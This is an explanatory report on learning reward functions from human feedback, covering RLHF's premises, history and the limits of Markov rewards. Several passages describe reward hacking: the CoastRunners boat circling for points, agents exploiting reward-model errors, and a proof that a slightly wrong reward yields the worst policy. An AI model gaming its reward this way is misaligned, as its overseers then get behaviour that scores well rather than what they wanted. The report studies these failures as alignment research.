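# Learning Reward Functions from Human Feedback: The Framework and Its Assumptions

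## The problem and the framework in outline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, a number it receives after each step. The method works well when a task already has a measure of success, such as the score in a video game or the result of a chess game. Most tasks people want machines to do have no such measure, and defining one is surprisingly hard.

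One response is to learn the reward function from human feedback. People watch what the agent does and judge it, a second learning program fits a reward function to their judgements, and the agent trains on that function. Researchers have used this method on simulated robots and Atari games. Under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it also played a decisive role in fitting large language models to human objectives, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

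### The basic terms

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a room with a rug in the middle. It can cross the rug in 3 steps, 2 of them on the rug, or go around it in 5. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and each step on the rug reduces it by a further *w*, where *w* is how much the owner minds wear and dirt. The robot does not know *w*.

The state, *s* ∈ *S*, is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's position. An action, *a* ∈ *A*, is a move the agent can make. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short part of a trajectory.

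The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) assigns a number to each step from state *s* to state *s*′ through action *a*. For the robot, that number is −1 on the bare floor and −1 − *w* on the rug. The true reward is the function that expresses what the owner wants, if such a function exists.

The return adds up the rewards along a trajectory: *G* = *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …, where the discount rate γ shrinks later rewards. On an errand this short, γ can be 1. Crossing the rug then has a return of −3 − 2*w* and going round has −5, so crossing is better when *w* is below 1 and worse when it is above 1.

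*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of value and advantage. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, *V*π(*s*) = E[*G* | start in *s*, follow π]. The action value also fixes the first action, *Q*π(*s*, *a*) = E[*G* | start in *s*, take *a*, then follow π]. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, *A*π(*s*, *a*) = *Q*π(*s*, *a*) − *V*π(*s*), which measures how much better that action is than what the policy would do on average.

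Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the edge of the rug to decide whether to cross it or take the detour. The value of that spot is then −4 − *w*, halfway between the two returns. The advantage of crossing is 1 − *w*, and the advantage of the detour is *w* − 1. If *w* is 4, the value is −8, crossing has an advantage of −3 and the detour has an advantage of +3. Value and advantage depend on the policy, but the reward does not. If the robot always takes the detour, the detour's advantage drops to 0, even though its return is unchanged.

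### Why hand-written rewards fail

A designer in a hurry would count only steps and ignore the rug. This sets *w* to 0, so the robot would cross the rug every time. An owner whose *w* is 4 would then get a return of −11 on each trip when −5 was possible. Anyone who notices the omission can fix it, but a house contains many things like the rug, and nobody has a list of them.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses chess as an example of a task whose reward is easy to specify. A player who cares only about winning can fully specify the reward by assigning 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other position. In richer settings there may be infinitely many states, and specifying how good each one is would take more time and thought than anyone has.

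A sparse reward like the one for chess also gives a learner little information. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that the added terms tend to reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which involves a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared.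 It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. Circling earned more than any normal run of the course could, so the agent had not failed to learn. A more capable learner would probably have found the lagoon sooner.

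One boat in one game is little evidence of how often this happens, and OpenAI grants that easily measured stand-ins for the real goal often work well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves how much damage a small error can do, using an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach the goal state, which has a large reward *M*, it must first pass through a stepping stone with a reward of −1. It then returns to the common state for another long wait.

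Now suppose the written reward is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is *M*/20. The error is understandable, since stepping stones are useful. If *M* is 100 and the wait is about a thousand steps, the full circuit earns roughly 0.1 per step, while standing still on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the written reward therefore stands still. Under the true reward it loses 1 per step, and no policy in that environment can do worse.

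The mistake is to count value as reward. The stepping stone has a negative reward but a high value because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, produces the same outcome once *M* is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only this environment, but it applies to learned rewards as well as written ones, so learning the reward from feedback does not automatically prevent the problem.

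### What to achieve and how to achieve it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) sets out the framework in its general form. A reward model fitted to a user's feedback learns what to achieve, and an agent learns how to achieve it by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model in place of the true reward. The reinforcement learner handles credit assignment, so the user never has to work out which of the agent's many small actions led to a good result.

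*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system of this kind, in which the policy and the reward model are both neural networks. The policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories. The system cuts pairs of segments from these, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. The system then trains the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Meanwhile, it trains the policy to earn more of the reward that the model predicts, and the policy's new behaviour provides new clips to compare. These processes run in parallel, so the agent does not wait for the person's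 answers.

In the first round, the untrained delivery robot might sometimes cross the rug and sometimes go round it. The owner sees one trip of each kind and picks the detour, which raises the reward model's estimate of *w*. Once the estimate passes 1, the detour has the higher predicted return and the policy shifts towards it. In the next round most of the clips show detours, and the owner may object to something else, such as how close the robot comes to a vase.

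The reward model is useful largely because it saves human labour. A person could in principle supply the reward directly at each step, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1 per cent of their agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. Their experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. They also found that people had to keep giving feedback while the agent trained, because an agent may otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is a form of reward hacking.

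Leike and colleagues limit their scope to one agent and one user. They leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. They present the design as a research direction that may fail.

### Evaluative feedback

The owner's choice between two clips is an example of evaluative feedback, which is a person's judgement of behaviour the agent has shown. It may be a score, a label of "good" or "bad", or a choice between two behaviours. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) use the term only for a single number indicating to the agent how desirable its behaviour is, and they treat preferences between trajectories as a separate kind of guidance. Skalse and colleagues count trajectory preferences as evaluative feedback too. The wider definition is more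 convenient because scores and choices raise the same problem of inferring the reward function behind a person's reaction.

People can also guide an agent in other ways, which differ in what the person has to produce. For a demonstration, the owner steers the robot round the rug by remote control. For an instruction, the owner gives a sentence such as "keep off the rug", which a program must translate into routes before using it. For a hand-written reward, the owner types in *w* = 4. For evaluative feedback, the owner only watches the robot cross and presses "bad", or watches two trips and picks one.

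This matters most where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but still gives useful advice. Christiano and colleagues have in mind robots with many joints and non-human bodies. A person could hardly steer such a robot through a backflip but can easily watch it try one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent learning from demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and that people often demonstrate behaviour that differs from what they would want from a machine. For example, a cautious driver may well prefer to be a passenger in a faster car, or a fast driver in a slower one.

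Evaluative feedback is convenient, but it gives less information than a demonstration. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) compares kinds of feedback in a grid world with a rug, and the delivery robot example is a simplified version of it. In the paper's example, one comparison eliminates every reward function that rewards walking on the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal because both paths end there. A single demonstration eliminates more, because the person chose it over all the other possible paths, including those that miss the goal. Evaluative feedback is also limited to behaviour the robot has shown, so if the robot never tries the detour, the owner never gets to approve of it.

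### The case for the framework

The argument that an agent trained this way will do what the person wants rests on seven premises.

1. The goal can be written as a reward function. The owner's feelings about the rug must come down to a cost per step. If a second crossing on the same day bothers the owner more than the first, no single *w* is right, unless the state includes a record of earlier crossings.
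2. Feedback carries information about that reward. An owner who presses "good" after every trip to be encouraging reveals nothing about *w*.
3. There is enough information to settle the choices the agent will face. In this room it is enough to learn that *w* exceeds 1. In a room where the detour takes 9 steps, the robot needs to know whether *w* exceeds 3.
4. The human model, meaning the assumed rule that links a person's true reward to the feedback they give, is close enough to how people really respond. If the owner favours whichever clip ends nearer the door, while the program assumes that the owner is adding up costs, the estimate of *w* will come out wrong.
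5. People can judge what the agent does. A clip filmed from the ceiling may not show the mud on the wheels.
6. The learned reward stays accurate when an agent optimises it. A reward model that has seen only crossings and detours may mistake the fringe of the rug for bare floor, and training may steer the robot straight to the fringe.
7. The trained agent behaves as the learned reward requires. Even with *w* exactly right, a robot that explored too little may never discover the detour. Leike and colleagues call a mismatch of this kind the reward-result gap.

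Leike and colleagues name only two assumptions. The first is that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, which combines most of what premises 1 to 4 state separately. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and premise 5 depends on this. They treat the dangers behind premises 6 and 7 as research challenges.

How closely each premise must hold depends on the task. In the rug room, if the owner's *w* is 4, any estimate above 1 produces the right behaviour, so a few careless answers or a crude model of the human may do no harm. In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, a slight error in the reward is enough to produce the worst possible policy.

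## Where the framework came from

Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 system from much older ideas. Training by reward comes from animal psychology, and the idea that one number can express what a person wants comes from philosophy and economics. Statisticians worked out how to turn choices into scores, and control engineers how to maximise a total over time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace most of these origins in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They argue that the framework treats these fields' numbers as the same thing, although the fields meant different things by them.

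### Reward, utility, choice and control

The psychologist Edward Thorndike observed that animals tend to repeat actions that have satisfying results, which he called the law of effect. B. F. Skinner later developed a training method called shaping, in which the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning took its name and its notion of reward from this research. In these experiments, evolution had already made food rewarding to a hungry rat and the experimenter had already decided what the rat should learn, so the research offered no method for working out what the goal should be.

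Utility theory dealt with the goal itself. The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, told readers to consider how likely a good or an evil is as well as how large. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that everything in life could be measured on one scale of pleasure and pain. In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to infer a person's beliefs and the strength of their desires from their bets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms of consistency chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility.

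Real people are less consistent than that, and may answer the same question differently on different days. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure preferences. He assumed that each item makes an impression that varies around a fixed average, so the frequency with which people rank one item above another shows how far apart the averages are. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model for paired comparisons in 1952, and Duncan Luce gave a general theory of such choices in 1959. If the delivery robot's owner picks the detour nine times out of ten, these models give a larger *w* than if the owner picks it six times out of ten. Christiano and colleagues compare their version to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. All these models assume a stable score behind the varying answers.

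Optimal control supplied the method for choosing actions once a score has been specified. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to find the best sequence of decisions by working backwards. The value of a situation is the most the agent can get by adding the next reward to the value of the situation that follows. If *w* is 4, the best return from the edge of the rug is −5, which the robot gets by taking the detour. A robot one step further back can subtract 1 for the extra step and get −6, without comparing whole routes again. Bellman's method assumes that the designer knows the costs and that the rules of the environment stay the same. From the 1980s, reinforcement learning algorithms such as temporal-difference learning and Q-learning let an agent estimate these values by trial and error without knowing the rules in advance, though someone still had to supply the reward.

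### From demonstrations to preferences

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem now called inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is maximising. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell hoped that this would help to model human and animal behaviour, which is difficult to specify by hand. A designer could also provide examples of good behaviour instead of writing a reward function.

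Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy copied from the examples useless, while the reward function still applies. If the owner moves the rug, a robot that has memorised a route may walk straight across it, but one that has learned *w* = 4 can work out a new route.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for the problem and described the full set of reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. That set is large, since any *w* above 1 makes the owner's detour optimal and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had already noticed this difficulty in 1998. To deal with it, Ng and Russell added a rule of thumb for choosing the reward function that most clearly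 separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Their method also needed a person who could perform the task well, because it treated the demonstrations as optimal.

Live human reward removed the need for a demonstrator, because people only had to react to what the agent did. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*, 2001) tried this in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted and acted out scenes. Their program, Cobot, could start a conversation topic, introduce two users or begin a word game, and anyone present could reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000, it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. It learned separate values for each user so that a few enthusiastic trainers would not decide its behaviour for everyone.

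Cobot learned to match the tastes of users who had clear ones, yet its average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. The falling average, which would normally mean that a reinforcement learner was getting worse, therefore partly reflected how people gave rewards.

Cobot treated the users' signals directly as reward. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal's agent, which worked in a virtual kitchen, similarly added the trainer's signal to a reward from the environment. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, instead trained a model to predict the person's feedback. Their system, TAMER, could choose actions by predicted approval even when the trainer was absent, and could generalise to situations the trainer had never judged.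 Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered each action's long-term effects, so TAMER did not add up predicted rewards over time. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same action earns less praise later.

Comparisons avoid some of the trouble with scores. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) observes that in many real tasks numerical feedback is unavailable, or designers make up the numbers to suit the algorithm. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that plans cancer treatment. The patient's death should count as infinitely bad, but an infinite penalty breaks standard algorithms, and any finite penalty is arbitrary. A doctor who could not defend any particular number might still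 be able to say which of two courses of treatment went better.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In the method one group described in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program uses the rankings to estimate the return of other policies and propose a better one. That group's follow-up, *APRIL* (2012), was for experts who can't write a reward function or demonstrate the task but can rank the behavior they see. The other group, which included Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, ranked the actions available in a given state.

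Some of these early methods learned a policy directly from the rankings. Others first learned a numerical utility function, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could then maximise. The framework in this report descends from the second group, which worked on small problems. Christiano and colleagues note that the 2012 system handled continuous tasks with only four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen. Aaron Wilson and colleagues designed a method that compared short segments instead of whole trajectories, an idea that Christiano and colleagues adopted. Wilson's team ran their experiments without human participants, using simulated answers drawn from their own model of the human.

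Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up by replacing the hand-picked features with neural networks, and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Their contractors compared short clips, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work but less than ten times as much human time. On some tasks the agents did better than agents trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human judgements may give an agent more guidance along the way than the game's own score does.

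A person still had to be able to judge the clips. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed extending the method to tasks too complex for a person to evaluate alone. In their approach, called recursive reward modelling, agents trained on easier tasks would help the user judge the next agent.

### Language models

Starting in 2019, researchers applied the framework to text, where no game score or physical measurement can be used to decide which of two answers is better. Lambert and colleagues describe how this work developed. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues (2020) switched to pairs and concentrated on summaries. Systems that browsed the web and answered general questions followed in 2021 and 2022, and then chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the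 name RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022, where it meant much the same as preference-based reinforcement learning.

In the robot experiments, the agent had to plan over many steps to earn a high total reward, but in the standard set-up for language, the reward model scores only the finished response, so the whole response counts as one action. The feedback for language also comes from many paid workers, whereas Leike and colleagues had limited their proposal to a single user. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with human choices only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the mismatch may arise because workers disagree with each other, and a single score can't reproduce conflicting choices.

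Preferences are no longer the only training signal for these models. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers can check a mathematical answer or run a program against tests, and that they turn to preferences when a question has no right answer.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert and colleagues argue that this history combined costs, rewards and preferences, which are different things. In control engineering, a cost is usually a measurable physical quantity, such as energy, with a definite minimum. A reward is a signal that steers an animal or a program towards a goal that is already clear. A preference is a person's judgement that one thing is better than another, and it can change with the context, the layout of the screen or how many examples the person has already labelled. The framework turns preferences into a reward and maximises it with methods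 that engineers developed for costs.

They identify four assumptions that it inherits from the older fields:

1. Human preferences and goals exist.
2. It is possible to quantify and measure all of them.
3. A higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour.
4. Problems of reward maximisation have optimal solutions.

Scholars have disputed even the first assumption. Lambert and colleagues cite Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast for the view that "preference" may be only a convenient label for a mixture of psychological dispositions, social norms, duties and legal constraints. They challenge the second by citing the economist Albert Hirschman, who noted that people also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish not to want it, and a single choice will not reveal both. The third suits an agent with one clear goal but is doubtful when one function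 has to represent the conflicting wishes of many people. The fourth comes from Bellman's setting, where the costs are known and the environment's rules are fixed.

Some of these assumptions are more vulnerable than others. The second is stronger than the framework needs, since the delivery robot only has to learn whether *w* is above 1, not everything its owner cares about. The fourth holds if taken literally, because a language model can write only finitely many responses of a given maximum length, so at least one must have the highest score, however bad the reward model is. The more important question is whether the highest-scoring response is good, which the third assumption already covers.

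The history alone cannot settle that question, because methods often work well outside the field that produced them, but it does show which guarantees need rechecking. The fall in Cobot's average reward is direct evidence that human reward can drift in a way that the cost of fuel in a control problem does not.

Lambert's later book restates the argument without the numbered assumptions. In the chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different language models, and asks which is better. Unlike a question about who is president, this one has no correct answer. Lambert concludes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of quality into one number.

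Lambert goes further in the lecture that accompanies the book, saying that essentially none of the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem hold in RLHF, and that developers have adopted the optimisers of reinforcement learning without their guarantees. Lambert also calls reducing preferences to rewards the root cause of many of the biases in RLHF. That claim is harder to establish, since careless labelling or an unrepresentative group of workers could produce similar biases.

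### A target or a measurement

One reply is that a training target can be useful without faithfully measuring anyone's preferences. Lambert and colleagues accept part of this. They use the term "reward model" because developers use these models as optimisation targets, not as accurate representations of human values. In the book, Lambert adds that developers in practice use RLHF mostly to improve performance on particular skills.

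Earlier work supports the reply. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. Similarly, Knox and Stone pointed out that if TAMER's model ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would, the agent behaves just as it would with the trainer's exact scores, however wrong the model's scores are.

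Both results still depend on the person having something definite for the agent to match. Abbeel and Ng measure success by the expert's own reward function, so they assume the expert has one. Knox and Stone need the trainer to have a ranking of the actions, and the model has to reproduce that ranking in every state the agent visits.

Developers also need a way to tell whether the target is useful. Christiano and colleagues could check their agents' real scores in the Atari games. Lambert and colleagues observe that developers of language models judge a reward model by whether it is good for the task they eventually want done. When that task is writing a better poem, developers have to ask people which poem they prefer, and the answers are open to the same doubts as the feedback that trained the model.

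## Whether human goals can be written as a reward function

An owner who minds every step on the rug equally has a goal that fits into one number, *w*. Premise 1 requires that other goals also fit into a number per step. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, made a general claim of this kind in 2004, called the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can ...".

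A scalar is a single number, the cumulative sum is the return, and the expected value is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Researchers have tried several meanings and reached different conclusions.

### From consistent preferences to a reward per step

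Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. Since chance plays a part, the preferences also cover lotteries, in which each history has some probability. Four of their conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem:

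1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is equally happy with both. Having no view is ruled out.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers the detour to the crossing, and the crossing to a trip through the flower bed, also prefers the detour to the flower bed.
3. Independence: someone who prefers the detour to the crossing still does so if a coin toss will decide whether the robot makes the trip or stays at home.
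4. Continuity: if the detour is best, the crossing second and a broken vase worst, then some gamble between the detour and the broken vase is exactly as good as the crossing.

A person whose preferences obey all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility *u*. But *u* assigns a value to a whole history, and the agent needs a reward at each step. We can always convert utility into rewards by setting the reward for step *t* after history *h* to the change in utility that the step causes, *r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*, then *t*) − *u*(*h*). These rewards add up to the utility of the full history. However, each one depends on everything that came before, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

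A reward that depends only on the current step is called Markov, and most reward learning assumes one. To guarantee that it exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It concerns what happens to a preference between two histories, *A* and *B*, when the same step *t* comes before both:

*u*(*t*, then *A*) − *u*(*t*, then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

The extra step may weaken the preference by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, which must be the same for every *A* and *B*. Preferences obey all five axioms exactly when *u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*). This is the ordinary return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

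Two coin tosses show what the new axiom requires when γ is 1 and each of the robot's trips counts as one step. In the first toss, heads means two crossings and tails means a single detour. In the second, heads means a crossing and then a detour, and tails means a single crossing. Each toss has two crossings and one detour across its two outcomes, so the axiom requires the owner to be indifferent between the tosses. But an owner who minds a second crossing on the same day more than the first will prefer the second toss. A smaller γ does not help, because it makes the second crossing count less than the first, while this owner minds it more.

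Psychologists have found many ways people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so a person who chooses inconsistently may still have a goal that satisfies the axioms. This defends the hypothesis but does little to help anyone learning a reward from feedback, because people's choices are the evidence for what the goal is.

### A task with no Markov reward

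In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task in terms of behaviour, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They used an example with two states and two actions to prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The example fits the delivery robot if we change the labels. The robot's route runs through a hall and then a porch, and in each it can keep left or right. The owner does not care which side it takes, as long as it keeps to the same side in both so that people know how to pass it. The owner therefore accepts "always left" and "always right" but not the two mixtures. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

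| Hall, porch | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | *R*(hall, left) + *R*(porch, left) | Yes |
| Right, right | *R*(hall, right) + *R*(porch, right) | Yes |
| Left, right | *R*(hall, left) + *R*(porch, right) | No |
| Right, left | *R*(hall, right) + *R*(porch, left) | No |

The two acceptable returns contain the same four numbers as the two unacceptable ones, so the totals are equal. If both acceptable policies earn the best possible return, *V*, then the two unacceptable policies earn 2*V* between them. Neither can earn more than *V*, so each earns exactly *V* and is also optimal.

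Discounting makes no difference. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal actions in each place, and any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy. Letting the acceptable policies be slightly worse than optimal doesn't help either, because they cannot both beat both mixtures when the two pairs have equal totals.

A designer writing the reward by hand could reward the left side. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. Learning from feedback is harder. The owner watches clips of all four routes and prefers either consistent route to either mixture. No Markov reward fits those preferences, so judging more clips would not help.

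Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. The robot should keep left in the porch if it kept left in the hall, and keep right if it kept right. Under the axiom, a shared first step can weaken a preference but never reverse it, so these two preferences cannot both hold. Including the side the robot took in the hall as part of the state solves the problem, because the reward can then penalise a change of side.

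Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient test of whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a known, finite environment. They ran it on batches of 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every batch contained some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of these grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The results show that the corridor is not an isolated case, but they don't measure how often human goals are inexpressible, because random sets are a poor sample of what people want.

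The paper also proves that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. This theorem matters more for a robot that moves from one home to another.

### Rewarding the whole history

Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function always exists. They take the set *H* of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in *H*. As long as *H* is not empty, they argue, every optimal policy for this reward stays in *H* with certainty. Strictly, the argument also requires that some policy can stay in *H* with certainty. For example, if the floor is so slippery that every policy risks breaking a vase, no reward function can guarantee that the vase stays intact.

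Such a reward can express the corridor task, since *H* can contain only the two acceptable histories, all-left and all-right. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with the corridor's length. A corridor with 20 stretches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways through, while a Markov reward for it consists of 40 numbers. A learner that treated every history separately would need feedback on all 1,048,576, and most agents have far more than two options at each step. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards out of their study partly because of this growth.

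Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of a suitable reward function is not enough. The reward model must be able to represent it, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and the agent's behaviour must then come close enough to *H*. The construction is also somewhat circular, because whoever writes down *H* must already know which behaviour is acceptable, which is what the feedback was meant to reveal. Classifying histories only as acceptable or unacceptable also fails to distinguish a robot that changes sides once from one that knocks its owner down, since both histories lie outside *H*.

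A small memory is often a good compromise. With a reward machine, the reward depends on the current step and on a memory with a fixed number of settings. Remembering which side the robot first took is enough for a corridor of any length. The designer still has to know what the memory should record. This is easy for the corridor but harder for keeping a promise, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives as one example of a preference that stretches over time.

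The standard set-up for language models avoids part of the difficulty, though the reward model must still give each response a single number. It reads the whole response before scoring it, so it can penalise a last paragraph that contradicts the first.

### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of goal that are hard to express as a Markov reward. They count a goal as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly, rather than just identifying the best one, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. By this standard, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This rules out putting safety strictly before speed, maximising whichever objective is doing worst, and going as fast as possible while keeping damage below a limit.

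Suppose the owner wants the quickest deliveries, provided that the chance of crossing the rug on any trip is no more than one half. A robot that always crosses exceeds this limit, so the owner prefers one that always takes the detour. Now suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether each robot takes the detour or its usual route. The crossing robot now crosses half the time, which is within the limit, and averages 4 steps, while the other robot still takes 5. The owner now prefers the crossing robot, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

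Bowling and colleagues build a similar example and conclude that goals with such limits do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". One could equally conclude that the hypothesis is false, since the owner has asked for something ordinary. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a sensible goal has to obey independence, and the mathematics does not settle that question.

A reward for the whole trip would not help here, because the limit is on the chance of a crossing, which no single trip reveals. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. A person may want some outcome to have at least a 50 per cent chance and not care how much higher the chance is. No function that scores trajectories can express this when the agent maximises the average score, because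 a higher chance of the outcome always gives a higher average.

Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that picks it out, where a policy is acceptable if it scores at least a set minimum on every reward. The corridor example needs two rewards. The first gives +1 for keeping left in the hall, −1 for keeping left in the porch and 0 for keeping right. The second reverses the signs. Both consistent policies score 0 on each reward. Either mixture scores +1 on one and −1 on the other, so a minimum of 0 on both excludes it.

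Risk aversion is also hard to express as a reward function. Many people would take a certain return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a curved utility function, in which each further unit of return adds less utility. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard functions of this type when the discount rate is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, the return under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return under the other, so it cannot be a curved function of it.

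A Markov reward generally cannot capture a cautious agent's preferences, because the agent's choice depends on how much it has already earned and the reward takes no account of that. However, the proof covers trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a designer who knows the layout can build the agent's utility curve into the reward, but that reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

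The third kind of goal concerns what the agent could do. An owner might want the robot always to be able to return to its charger, whether or not it does. An ordinary reward can express this in any one house by penalising rooms whose doors lock behind the robot, but no single ordinary reward does so in every house, because the doors differ. Someone would have to list the dangerous rooms for each house, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in places nobody has mapped. Skalse and Abate suggest that such goals would be useful for robots trained in simulation, where a small inaccuracy can hide a danger.

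Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and determined, for every pair, whether each can express everything the other can. They found none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Some goals can't be expressed even by a function that can give each policy any score. For example, ranking policies by safety, with speed used only to break ties, can produce an order that no assignment of single numbers reproduces. If the number of policies is finite, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking, but this can fail when policies choose actions at random, because the probabilities can vary continuously.

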